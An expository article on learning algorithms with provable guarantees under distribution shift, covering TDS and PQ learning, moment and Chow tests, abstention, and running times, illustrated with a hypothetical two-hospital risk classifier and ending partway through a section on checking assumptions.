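# Provably Efficient Learning Under Distribution Shift: Whether Its Guarantees Can Be Used in Practice

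## The problem of trusting a classifier on a new population

A classifier is a rule that uses the measurements of a case to assign it a label, such as "high risk" or "low risk". A learning algorithm builds the rule from cases with known labels. The standard theory assumes that later cases come from the same population as these earlier ones. Distribution shift occurs when that assumption fails, for example when the classifier is used on different patients, or on the same kind of patients measured with different instruments. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that many models trained to detect skin cancer or pneumonia have performed badly on new cases, often because of shift.

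Some learning algorithms have proven guarantees under distribution shift. Given unlabelled cases from the new population, they either return a classifier with a bound on its error there or return none. Whether anyone can rely on such a guarantee with real data depends on exactly what has been proven and under what assumptions.

### Two hospitals

Stavropoulos, in *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift*, illustrates the problem with two hospitals. To make the example concrete, suppose Hospital A has 10,000 patient records. Each record contains 20 measurements, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across A's records, and a label for whether the patient had a certain complication within a year. Hospital B has 2,000 records with the same 20 measurements but no labels, because the year is not over. Someone at B must decide now whether to use A's classifier.

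The training distribution is the population that supplied the labelled data, here A's patients. The target distribution, which many papers call the test distribution, is the population on which the classifier will be used, here B's patients. Let x be a patient's measurements, y the true label and h the classifier. The error rate of h at B, err(h; B), is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a random patient of B. Hospital A can estimate err(h; A) by holding out some of its labelled records and counting h's mistakes on them. Hospital B can't estimate err(h; B) this way because it has no labels to check h's predictions against.

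Hospital B can differ from hospital A in two ways. Its patients may be older, so different values of x occur, but a patient with given measurements would get the same label at either hospital. This is covariate shift. Or B's doctors may record milder cases as complications, which changes the labelling rule itself. Unlabelled records show the first kind of difference but not the second. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of covariate shift. A detector of abnormal lung scans, trained on scans from before 2019, may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes, because the scans are of a new kind even though the meaning of "abnormal" hasn't changed.

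Guarantees also refer to a concept class, the family of rules the learner searches. The simplest useful class for the hospitals is the halfspaces, or linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the 20 measurements with a threshold. In the realizable setting, one rule in the class labels every patient at both hospitals correctly. The agnostic setting does not assume such a rule exists. Clinical data will nearly always need the agnostic setting, since two patients with the same 20 measurements can have different outcomes.

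"Efficient" refers to how an algorithm's running time grows with the number of measurements and with 1/ε, where ε is the error that the user will tolerate. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of these two quantities. In exponential time, each added measurement multiplies the running time by a constant factor. Quasipolynomial time lies between the two, with a power that grows slowly, for instance like the logarithm of 1/ε.

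### Why unlabelled records cannot settle it

Suppose that all of A's patients are under 60, that none of them had the complication, and that all of B's patients are 60 or over. Consider two possible truths:

- No patient ever has the complication.
- No patient under 60 has it, and every patient of 60 or over does.

Both possible truths fit every label at A and are consistent with B's unlabelled records. Whatever a classifier predicts at B, its error rates under the two truths add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time under one of them. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better algorithm will help. A method with a guarantee must therefore make an assumption that rules out one of the truths, be allowed to decline to predict, or obtain labels from B.

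A classifier can fail on a new population even when, unlike these two hospitals, the old and new populations look similar. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with a single measurement between 0 and 1 and classifiers that compare it with a threshold. The training cases sit at the odd multiples of a tiny step, all with label 0, and the target cases sit at the even multiples, all with label 1. No interval contains noticeably more of one population than of the other, so the two look alike to a threshold classifier. No value has two labels, so covariate shift holds, and each population has its own perfect threshold. Yet the best classifier for the training cases is wrong on nearly every target case.

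They used constructions like this to prove that covariate shift does not suffice for learning when combined with only one of two other conditions, similar inputs or a single classifier that does well on both populations. Those two conditions together do suffice, and covariate shift then adds nothing, so they call it "in a sense irrelevant" here. With 20 continuous measurements, hardly any patient at B exactly matches a patient at A, so covariate shift, which is an assumption about identical patients, constrains almost nothing in the data.

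### The classical bound

Those two sufficient conditions appear as terms in the standard result of domain adaptation, the field that studies learning on one population for use on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a version of it. It needs two quantities. The joint error λ is the smallest value of err(f; A) + err(f; B) that any single classifier f in the class achieves. The discrepancy disc(A, B) is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the pair disagrees at A and how often it disagrees at B. Then, for every h in the class,

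err(h; B) ≤ err(h; A) + λ + disc(A, B).

To prove the bound, let f be the classifier that achieves λ. At B, h can be wrong only where f is wrong or where h and f disagree, so err(h; B) is at most err(f; B) plus their rate of disagreement at B. Moving from B to A changes that rate by at most disc(A, B). At A, h and f can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most err(h; A) + err(f; A). The two error terms for f add up to λ.

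As an invented example, if A's classifier is wrong for 4% of A's patients, λ is 3% and the discrepancy is 6%, then the error at B is at most 13%. But nobody can estimate λ without labels from B. If B's doctors recorded complications so differently that λ was really 30%, the measured error at A and the discrepancy would still be 4% and 6%.

The discrepancy can in principle be measured, since it involves only inputs, but guaranteeing a useful estimate takes a very large sample. For m unlabelled records from each hospital, Ben-David and colleagues add a term for sampling error, 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where δ is the permitted probability of failure and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is. For halfspaces on 20 measurements, v is 21. With m = 2,000 and δ = 5%, the term adds about 1.68, or 168 percentage points, to a bound on a quantity that cannot exceed 100%. Reducing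 it to 5 points would take some 4.3 million records from each hospital. The constants are worst-case ones and real samples fluctuate far less, but a guarantee can rely only on an inequality that has been proved.

The deeper obstacle was computing the discrepancy, which is defined over all pairs of classifiers. The known algorithms for finding the worst pair take exponential time even for halfspaces. If a faster, approximate search misses the worst pair, it underestimates the discrepancy, and the resulting "bound" may lie below the true error. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof of hardness, showing that even deciding whether the discrepancy is small is NP-hard for halfspaces, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

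Ignoring the class and comparing the two populations directly does not help either. The natural measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations give to any set of patients. In *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) recall that, for n yes-or-no measurements, telling the uniform distribution from one at distance ε takes on the order of 2^(n/2)/ε² records, or about 100,000 for n = 20 and ε = 0.1. They also recall that, for continuous measurements, no finite number of records is enough to confirm that a population is Gaussian (follows the bell curve).

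### One verdict for the whole population: TDS learning

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan got round the obstacle by letting the learner refuse. In testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, the learner receives labelled records from A and unlabelled ones from B. It either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier h. In the realizable setting it must satisfy two conditions:

- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ over the records drawn, if the learner accepts, then err(h; B) ≤ ε.
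- Completeness: if the inputs at A and B have the same distribution, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Soundness holds for any input distribution at B, but the efficient learners need A's inputs to follow a distribution of a stated form, such as the standard Gaussian. The learner never has to calculate the discrepancy, because it may refuse whenever some easily computed check fails.

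If ε = δ = 5% and the learner accepts, B can expect mistakes on at most about 100 of every 2,000 patients. If the learner rejects, B gets no classifier and no guarantee about any classifier's error. Completeness is needed because a learner that always rejected would still be sound.

Completeness applies only when the two input distributions are identical, and no two hospitals have identical distributions, so a learner could satisfy the definition and still refuse every real hospital, including B. Researchers have responded with tolerant learners, which must also accept when the total variation distance between the distributions is below a tolerance θ, and universal learners, which must accept every target distribution that has certain mild properties. Tolerance weakens the error guarantee. In the realizable case, one construction in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution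 Shift* (2026) guarantees an error of at most 2θ + 2ε, which is 20% when θ and ε are both 5%.

A rejection is evidence that the inputs at A and B differ, but A's classifier might still do perfectly well at B. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) describes the alternative to acceptance as detecting "harmful distribution shift", but the definition doesn't require the shift to be harmful.

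The guarantee allows a 5% chance that the learner accepts and the classifier is bad. If the learner would accept only one in ten samples drawn from B, up to half of those acceptances could be wrong. The remedy is to demand a much smaller δ, which Klivans and colleagues showed how to get by repeated runs.

The guarantee is weaker in the agnostic setting. When the learner accepts, the usual bound on its error at B is λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves at A. Suppose B is identical to A and the best halfspace errs on 5% of patients. Then λ is 10%, and with ε = 5% the learner can guarantee only that its error is at most 20%. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) uses a stricter training target to remove opt from the bound, which would lower it to 15% in this example.

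The λ term cannot be removed from the error bound. Klivans and colleagues proved this using, in effect, a hospital B whose inputs match A's exactly but whose labels are all reversed. Completeness requires the learner to accept, and its classifier is then wrong about almost everyone. The certificate is still true, because λ is 1 and the bound permits any error. They call this case contrived, but a milder version is quite ordinary. If B labels 10% of patients by a different convention, the learner still accepts, and the error can rise by ten percentage points with no warning.

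### Patient by patient: PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier allowed a finer kind of refusal. A PQ learner (P and Q stand for the training and target distributions) outputs a classifier h and a selector, which decides for each patient whether h answers or abstains. With probability at least 1 − δ, two rates must be small, and in the original definition their sum is at most ε:

- the share of A's patients on whom the selector abstains;
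- the share of B's patients whom h answers and gets wrong.

Trusting a classifier on a new population, B, requires both abstention and unlabelled records from B. The classifier must be able to abstain because any classifier makes some mistakes, and a new population can consist largely of the cases it gets wrong. The unlabelled records are needed because scans of a new disease, for example, may each look normal alone and form a suspicious cluster only when examined together.

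Goldwasser and colleagues measure abstention at A, although B's patients are the ones who need answers, because no method could promise few abstentions at B. B's patients may be unlike anyone at A, and then the right response is to abstain on all of them. The paper instead bounds abstentions at B relative to those at A. Suppose the selector abstains on 2% of A's patients. Then, counting only kinds of patients at most three times as common at B as at A, the patients it abstains on at B make up at most 6% of B's population.

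The error rate also needs care, because its denominator is all of B's patients, including those for whom the classifier abstains. With ε = 5%, the definition allows about 100 wrong answers per 2,000 patients. If the selector lets through only 400 of those patients, a quarter of the answers doctors see could be wrong. B should divide ε by the share of patients answered before comparing it with any clinical standard. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that when a group is missing from the training data, abstentions will fall mostly on that group, and that it is better to collect more representative data or not to use machine learning at all.

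### Where the definitions came from

PQ learning dates from 2020. Its algorithms were efficient only if they had a subroutine for finding the best-fitting classifier in the class, a problem that is NP-hard even for very simple classes.

The second root is testable learning, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced in 2022 for a problem without any shift. Fast agnostic learners assume that the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian. If such a learner returns a classifier with 12% error on A's held-back records, A cannot tell whether 12% is the best that any halfspace can do or whether the learner failed because the assumption was wrong. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) calls this a major and often overlooked issue. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan paired the learner with a tester. If the tester accepts, the classifier's error is, with high probability, within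 ε of the best in the class. If the inputs do follow the assumed distribution, the tester probably accepts. The tester checks only the properties that the learner relies on, since it is impossible to establish that the data are Gaussian.

In 2023, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan extended that idea to shifted populations and obtained the first efficient algorithms for basic classes that assume nothing about the target distribution. A PQ learner always yields a TDS learner. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved the converse for learners that also assume nothing about the training distribution. Known hardness results for PQ learning therefore apply to such TDS learners, so the efficient ones must assume something about the training distribution.

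### The questions for hospital B

The person deciding at B has to answer several questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later answers useless.

1. Would the same patient get the same label at both hospitals? Only people who know how each hospital records complications can say. If they do not know, B needs labels.
2. Does B want one verdict for all its patients, or can its staff take over the patients on whom a classifier abstains?
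3. Do A's 10,000 records fit what the learner assumes about the training distribution, and do 2,000 records from B buy a bound below the error that B can live with?
4. If no proven learner qualifies, how reliable are the working approximations, which test for harmful shift or estimate the error at B, on shifts like this one?
5. What would a few hundred labelled records from B cost, and would they make the rest unnecessary?
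6. Who will watch the classifier once it is in use, given that B's own population will change?

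## Choosing among the provable learners

The efficient TDS and PQ learners each fit a classifier to A's labelled records and then check some property of the inputs that stops the classifier's error from growing at B. The choice of property determines how complicated the true labelling rule may be and how much label noise the guarantee allows. It also determines whether B gets one verdict for all its patients or can abstain on individual ones. Below, d is the number of measurements, which is 20 for the hospitals.

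### Moment matching

A moment of a population is the average of a product of measurements. Average age is a moment of degree 1, and the average of age times blood pressure is a moment of degree 2. With 20 measurements there are 230 moments up to degree 2 and 10,625 up to degree 4. The most general learner of Klivans and colleagues works by comparing them:

1. Compute B's moments up to degree 2k.
2. Reject if any of them differs noticeably from the same moment of the training distribution.
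3. Otherwise fit a polynomial p of degree k to A's labels, coded as +1 and −1, by least squares. Output the classifier that predicts +1 wherever p is positive.

The proof uses a result called a transfer lemma. If p and q are polynomials of degree k, their squared difference (p − q)² is a polynomial of degree 2k, so its average over a population is a weighted sum of moments up to degree 2k. If those moments are the same at A and B, the average of (p − q)² is too. Two polynomials that are close at A are therefore also close at B, even if the hospitals differ in other ways.

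The lemma does not yet cover the true rule f, which jumps between −1 and +1 and so is not a polynomial. A polynomial can track f well on A's patients and still be far from it on a kind of patient that is rare at A and common at B. Sandwiching polynomials deal with this. Suppose there are polynomials p_down and p_up of degree k with p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every possible patient x. Then for every patient

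(p − f)² ≤ 2(p − p_down)² + 2(p_up − p_down)²,

and f no longer appears on the right. Both terms on the right are squared differences of polynomials, so their averages at B match their averages at A. If some rule in the class fits the labels well, those averages are small at A, because p and p_down both lie close to the labels there and p_up lies close to p_down. Wherever the classifier's prediction differs from f, p is at least 1 away from f, so the error rate at B is at most the average of (p − f)². The learner never has to find p_down and p_up, since the proof needs only their existence.

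A small example has a single Gaussian measurement x and the rule "complication if x is above 3", which outputs 1 for a complication and 0 otherwise. The constant 0 is never above the rule's output, and (x/3)⁴ is never below it. The average of x⁴ under a standard Gaussian is 3, so the average gap between these two polynomials is 3/81, or 3.7%. Therefore, in any population with the same fourth moment, at most 3.7% of patients have x above 3.

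The transfer lemma requires the average squared gap to be small, a condition called L2 sandwiching. L1 sandwiching requires only a small average gap. L2 sandwiching can require polynomials of much higher degree, because polynomials grow quickly far from the centre of the data and squaring magnifies the rare large gaps there.

The running time is about d^O(k), where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and then gives a label. For a tree of size s, k grows only like log(s/ε), assuming the measurements are independent fair coin flips. For halfspaces on Gaussian inputs, k grows much faster, like 1/ε².

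Moment matching has two further drawbacks. Klivans and colleagues prove an error bound of 32λ + ε for it under label noise. If the best halfspace misclassifies 2% of patients at each hospital, λ is 4% and the bound is above 100%. The test also rejects over differences that are irrelevant to the classifier. If blood pressure varies more at B than at A, the learner rejects even when the true rule does not depend on blood pressure. The later methods remove one or both drawbacks, so moment matching is now mostly a component of other learners.

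Some natural classes have no efficient TDS learner. For example, a clinician might well expect a risk rule to be monotone, meaning that switching a yes-or-no risk factor from "no" to "yes" never lowers the predicted risk. Klivans and colleagues proved that any TDS learner for monotone rules on uniform inputs needs a number of records exponential in d, even when the labels contain no noise. The same holds for rules that label a convex region of Gaussian inputs.

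### Counting patients near the boundary

Halfspaces allow a more direct test. A halfspace through the origin predicts from the sign of a weighted sum, with no threshold. A's measurements have mean 0, so the boundary passes through the average patient. If the inputs are Gaussian, exactly half of A's patients have the complication.

In the realizable setting, A's labels nearly determine such a boundary. Two halfspaces through the origin whose boundaries meet at an angle β disagree on a share β/π of Gaussian inputs, so a halfspace with very few errors at A must lie within a small angle of the true one. The learner of Klivans and colleagues uses this as follows:

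1. Fit a halfspace to A's labels. With enough records, the true halfspace lies within an angle β of it. Call every halfspace within β a candidate.
2. For each of B's patients, check whether all the candidates give the same label. If they do not, the patient is uncertain.
3. Reject if more than 3ε/4 of B's patients are uncertain. Otherwise output the fitted halfspace.

The true halfspace is one of the candidates, so the fitted halfspace must be right wherever they all agree. Its error at B is therefore at most the share of uncertain patients there, whatever B's population looks like.

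Suppose A's records determine the boundary to within 0.014 radians, or 0.8 degrees. The uncertain patients are those whose direction from the origin is within 0.014 radians of the fitted boundary. A typical patient of A lies about √20 ≈ 4.5 from the origin, where the uncertain band extends about 0.014 × 4.5 ≈ 0.063 on either side of the boundary. Distance from the boundary follows a standard Gaussian at A, with density 0.399 at its centre, so the band holds about 2 × 0.063 × 0.399 ≈ 5% of A-like patients. An exact calculation, which accounts for patients' varying distances from the origin, gives 4.8%.

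About 100 of 2,000 patients resembling A's would be uncertain. If B has 110 uncertain patients, the error at B is at most 5.5%, plus a margin for sampling. If B has 400, the bound rises to 20%. With ε = 10%, the learner rejects when more than 150 patients are uncertain. The true error could still be tiny when the learner rejects, because the count includes every patient on whom some candidate could be wrong. At A, an angle of 0.014 radians limits the error to 0.45%, but the band holds about eleven times as many patients. That ratio grows roughly as the square root of d.

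The angle in this example is larger than the one in the published algorithm. For ε = 10% and d = 20, the algorithm sets the angle to about 0.0007 radians, because its proof uses a crude bound on how far patients lie from the origin. Locating the boundary twenty times more precisely takes roughly twenty times as many labelled records.

This test accepts many shifts that moment matching rejects. If B's patients are sicker and most lie far on the high-risk side, B has fewer uncertain patients than A, so the learner accepts.

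Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that the same band gives a PQ learner, which abstains on the uncertain patients and classifies the rest. Unlike PQ learners in general, it doesn't need unlabelled records from B, because under the Gaussian assumption A's labels determine the boundary almost completely.

Klivans and colleagues also give a version for noisy labels. It fits a halfspace with a noise-tolerant method, measures the error on held-back records from A, and then tests whether any halfspace at a nearby angle disagrees with the fitted one on too many of B's records. The training distribution must be isotropic (the measurements are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1) and log-concave (a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially, as in a Gaussian). The test can be set to accept any isotropic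 log-concave target, even one that differs from A. It runs in polynomial time, but its error bound is a constant times λ, plus ε, and the paper does not give the constant. Turning the bound into a percentage for hospital B would require working through the proof.

### When one label is rare

Most complications affect a minority of patients, so the boundary lies away from the average patient and the halfspace needs a threshold. Counting uncertain patients can then fail completely, as Klivans and colleagues show with a threshold of √d. For d = 20, that is about 4.5 standard deviations, and roughly four in a million of A's patients would have the complication. A's 10,000 records would almost certainly contain no cases, so they would provide no information about the direction in which cases lie.

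Every direction remains possible, so at least one candidate classifies each patient more than 4.5 from the origin as a case. About 46% of Gaussian patients are that far out. The learner would therefore have to reject even if B were identical to A, which completeness forbids. Shrinking the uncertain region would require a number of labelled records exponential in d.

Yet in this example each candidate taken alone calls almost nobody at A a case. The count goes wrong because it adds up the mistakes of all the candidates, although only one of them can be the truth. Klivans and colleagues therefore split the problem according to A's labels:

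- If nearly all the labels are the same, the learner proposes to predict that label for everyone. It compares B's moments with the Gaussian ones, but only up to a degree proportional to log(1/ε), and rejects on a mismatch.
- If both labels are reasonably common, it estimates the boundary and counts B's uncertain patients as before. The estimated direction is the average of each patient's measurements multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. The threshold is whichever value gives the fewest errors at A along that direction.

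The moments suffice in the lopsided case for the same reason as in the one-measurement example. A patient's score in a direction v is v·x, and its fourth power is a polynomial in the measurements, so matching moments of degree 4 fixes that power's average in every direction. Few of B's patients can then have extreme scores in any one direction, so few are cases, whichever candidate is true. Matching moments of higher degree gives tighter bounds.

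The running time is quasipolynomial, d^O(log(1/ε)), whereas moment matching alone would need an exponent of about 1/ε². The improvement depends on clean labels. Researchers believe that learning halfspaces from noisy labels takes an exponent of about 1/ε² even without shift, so for this class label noise would increase the running time more than an unknown shift does. This is the learner to use for a linear rule with a rare label, provided that the labels follow such a rule.

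### Testing one classifier instead of all pairs

The classical discrepancy compares all pairs of classifiers in the class, although B will use only one classifier. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore define a localized discrepancy, which uses only the trained classifier h and a chosen set of rules that might be the truth. It is the largest amount, over the rules f in that set, by which h disagrees with f more often at B than at A. A smaller set makes the test easier but the training harder, because training must guarantee that the truth lies in the set.

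Their most general test uses the whole class as the set. It compares Chow parameters, which are averages of the classifier's prediction times a product of measurements. Examples are the average prediction and the average of prediction times age. The test needs no labels from B because the predictions come from the classifier h. If h flags 12% of patients at A and 25% at B, its average prediction moves from −0.76 to −0.50 and the test rejects.

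With labels of +1 and −1, the rate at which h and f disagree is (1 − the average of h·f)/2. So it is enough to show that the average of h·f does not fall much at B. For every patient

h·f ≥ h·p_up − (p_up − p_down),

because f lies between the two polynomials and h is +1 or −1. The average of h·p_up is a weighted sum of Chow parameters, and the average of the gap is a weighted sum of ordinary moments. If both kinds of average match between the hospitals, h disagrees with f at B at most slightly more often than at A. Nothing in the argument is squared, so L1 sandwiching is enough.

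That made learning exponentially more efficient for logical circuits of fixed depth and produced the first TDS learner for rules defined by the sign of a quadratic polynomial. The error bound also improved from 32λ + ε to λ + opt + ε.

For hospital B, it is even more useful that h can be any classifier, so A's existing model may be a neural network or a clinical score. If the Chow test accepts, the model's error at B is at most its error at A, plus λ for the class, plus ε. The class and its sandwiching polynomials describe what the true labels might look like, and h need not belong to the class. B could test A's model without retraining it, though A's inputs would still have to follow the assumed distribution.

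Chandrasekaran and colleagues also give a much faster test for intersections of halfspaces, such as "high risk if each of three weighted scores is above its threshold". Each label must cover at least a share ε of the Gaussian distribution. If so, a learned intersection that is close enough to the truth on Gaussian inputs can differ from it only very far from the origin or very near the learned boundary. This holds at every point, so it applies to any target population. The tester counts B's patients near the boundary, checks that few lie far out, and runs in polynomial time. Training is slower and takes time exponential in k⁵/ε for k halfspaces. The test accepts any target with bounded fourth moments and no heavy concentration in any direction, including populations with several clusters.

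The faster test needs almost perfectly clean labels. Its guarantee holds only if λ is below roughly e^(−k/ε), which is about two in a billion for two halfspaces and ε = 10%, ignoring constants. Chow matching, the slower test, tolerates a λ on the order of ε. With clinical labels, where doctors disagree about individual cases, only Chow matching is realistic.

A method between these two handles rules that depend on only k combinations of the measurements and label a convex region of them. Training finds the relevant combinations. The tester then divides those k dimensions into a grid and checks that no cell holds far more of B's patients than expected under a Gaussian. The method's running time is polynomial in d but exponential in k. It would suit a case where a clinician is confident that two or three underlying factors decide the outcome, but it too assumes nearly clean labels.

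### Abstaining on single patients

Suppose 60 of B's 2,000 patients come from a new dialysis unit and have combinations of measurements rarely seen at A. A moment or Chow test may reject all 2,000 because of those 60. A PQ learner can abstain on the 60 and answer for the rest. Until 2024, however, the known PQ learners for general classes, such as Goldwasser and colleagues' Rejectron, relied on subroutines for problems believed to be intractable.

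Goel and colleagues replaced those subroutines with a procedure for removing outliers. It looks for a polynomial of degree k whose average square is at most 1 over A's patients but as large as possible over B's remaining patients. If this maximum is moderate, the procedure stops. Otherwise, it finds a cut-off above which B's patients are many times more common than A's, discards B's patients above it and searches again. The final selector abstains on any patient, at either hospital, who is above one of these cut-offs. The classifier is trained separately, by polynomial regression on A's labels.

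Moment matching requires B's averages to equal A's. This filtering ensures only that the average of any squared polynomial over B's remaining patients is at most a moderate multiple of its average at A, so an error that is small at A stays small at B. The procedure works even if an adversary chooses B's inputs to cause mistakes. It abstains on a share of B's patients that is at most the total variation distance between the hospitals plus ε. Because it controls only squared polynomials, it needs L2 sandwiching.

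That requirement was costly for DNF formulas, which are lists of alternatives such as "diabetic and over 60, or a smoker with a previous stroke". The best PQ learner for a DNF with s alternatives had a running time of about d^√s. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, from May 2026, brings this down to d^O(log² s) for a fixed error and abstention rate, which is quasipolynomial. Its filter takes the classifier h into account. With labels of 0 and 1, it runs as follows:

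1. Discard B's patients on whom some permitted polynomial takes an enormous value.
2. Search for a polynomial that is small on average at A and as large as possible over B's remaining patients. Do this separately among the patients whom h labels 1 and those whom it labels 0.
3. If the largest average found is at most a small tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise find a cut-off such that the patients beyond it make up at least R times as large a share of B as of A. Discard them and return to step 2.

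The share of B's population that each round removes is at least R times the share it removes of A's. The rounds together cannot remove more than all of B's population, so they remove at most 1/R of A's. A user who will accept abstention on 10% of A's patients sets R to about 10. Every search is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves efficiently.

This setting requires a looser standard than Chow matching. Suppose A's patients are spread evenly over a risk score from −1 to 1, B's are spread evenly over the positive scores, and h flags every positive score. A selector that rarely abstains at A must keep nearly all of B's patients. Then h flags every B patient it answers for but only half of A's patients, and no permissible filtering can make those averages match. The filter with R = 2, however, removes no one, because B's share of patients at any score is at most twice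 A's.

The looser standard raises the price of label noise. Let η be the permitted rate of abstention at A, and let λ_train and λ_test be the errors, at A and at B, of the rule that achieves the joint error. The share of B's patients whom h answers for and gets wrong is at most

λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε.

Suppose the best rule errs on 1% of A's patients, so that λ_train and opt are both 1%. The middle term is 40% if A can accept abstention on 5% of its patients, and falls to 10% if A can accept abstention on 20%. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In certain simple cases, either the error or the abstention rate must be at least on the order of √λ_train, which here is 10%.

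The gain for DNF formulas also matters only for large formulas. If we ignore the hidden constants and use natural logarithms, log² s stays below √s only once s, the number of alternatives, exceeds about 5,500, far more than any clinical rule contains. The first PQ learner for arbitrary combinations of a fixed number of halfspaces when A's inputs are log-concave may be more relevant to the hospitals. Its running time is polynomial in d for a fixed error, but the exponent grows extremely fast as the error shrinks.

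Iterative Chow Filtering is the best choice when B's staff can handle the cases the classifier abstains on and the labels are fairly clean. When labels are noisy and B can tolerate little abstention, its bound can be too large to be useful, while a single verdict from Chow matching is still informative.

### Real-valued neural networks

All these learners predict one of two labels. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended TDS learning to rules that output a number, such as the length of a hospital stay. The rule can be a neural network with any Lipschitz activation, meaning that the function each unit applies to its weighted inputs has a bounded rate of change. The sigmoid and the ReLU, the standard textbook activations, both qualify. The tails of the training distribution must fall off faster than exponentially.

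The running time is fully polynomial only for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. For these networks, A's inputs must also be bounded and hypercontractive. Hypercontractivity limits how often a polynomial of the measurements can be far above its average size. The polynomials that approximate such a network have too high a degree to list all their moments, so the learner uses a kernel, a formula that measures the similarity of two patients across all the polynomial terms at once. The learner builds a single matrix of these similarities from both hospitals' records.

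These guarantees cover rules that a small network can express, but not large pretrained networks. No comparable guarantees exist for the deep networks that hospitals buy. For a yes-or-no prediction from such a network, the Chow test is the closest available method because it works with any classifier.

### Comparing the running times

Clinical labels are noisy, so hospital B cannot use the realizable results, which include most of the faster learners. The polynomial-time learner for noisy halfspaces requires the boundary to pass through the average patient, so it does not suit a complication that affects one patient in ten. For a linear rule, that leaves Chow matching if B wants one verdict and Iterative Chow Filtering if it can handle abstentions. Their exponents are about 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴ respectively, so at ε = 10% the smaller is already 100 before constants.

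These exponents come from the sandwiching degree, so a lower degree for a class immediately gives a faster learner. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* has extended the known degree bounds to more classes and distributions.

In the table, "whole" means the learner accepts or rejects the entire target population, and "single" means it abstains on individual inputs. For "single", ε limits both the error at B and the abstention rate at A. "Uniform" means independent yes-or-no measurements, each equally likely to be yes or no. Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

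| Class of true rules | Training inputs | Labels | Abstention | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Isotropic log-concave | Noisy | Whole | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Halfspaces through the origin | Gaussian | Clean | Single | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Clean | Whole or single | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform | Noisy | Whole | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
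| All halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform | Noisy | Single | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces, neither label rare | Gaussian | Almost clean | Whole | training: polynomial in d, times e^O(k⁵/ε); testing: polynomial in d, k and 1/ε |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform | Noisy | Whole | d^Õ(k⁶/ε²) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform | Noisy | Single | d^Õ(k⁶/ε⁴) |
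| Any function of a fixed number of halfspaces | Isotropic log-concave | Noisy | Single | polynomial in d for fixed ε |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform | Noisy | Whole or single | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| DNF formulas of size s | Uniform | Noisy | Single | d^O(log² s) for fixed ε |
| Circuits of size s and depth t | Uniform | Noisy | Whole or single | d^((log s)^O(t)) for fixed ε |
| Signs of quadratic polynomials | Gaussian or uniform | Noisy | Whole | d^Õ(1/ε⁹) |
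| Networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units | Bounded, hypercontractive | Real-valued | Whole | fully polynomial |

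## Checking whether the guarantee applies and what it costs

Before hospital B relies on one of these learners, it has to know whether the learner's assumptions hold and whether 2,000 unlabelled records are enough.

| Assumption | Consequence if it is false | What the records can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| B's records are a random sample of the patients whom the classifier will later see | The certificate covers the wrong population | Little, since nobody has next year's records |
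| A's inputs follow the assumed distribution | The learner may accept a bad classifier, or reject a hospital identical to A | That it is false, but never that it is true |
| One rule in the class does well at both hospitals (λ is small) | The error bound is true but too high to be useful | A's labels can reveal that λ is large; only labels from B can reveal that it is small |
| The labels follow a rule in the class exactly (faster learners only) | The learner may accept a bad classifier | Exceptions at A, but not at B |
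| B's inputs have the same distribution as A's (needed only for acceptance) | The learner may reject a good classifier | Any large difference |

### The assumed training distribution

Most of the learners with proven guarantees require A's measurements to follow a Gaussian, an isotropic log-concave distribution or, for yes-or-no measurements, independent fair coin flips. Hospital records rarely fit any of these. Very ill patients give laboratory values a long tail, counts such as previous admissions take only whole values, and software often fills in missing values with the average, which puts a spike in the distribution. Log-concave distributions can be skewed, but they can't have spikes, very long tails or separate clusters of patients.

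Such failures are easy to detect in A's records. If a diagnosis were a fair coin flip, about 5,000 of A's 10,000 patients would have it, give or take 50, so a count of 1,000 would rule out the assumption.

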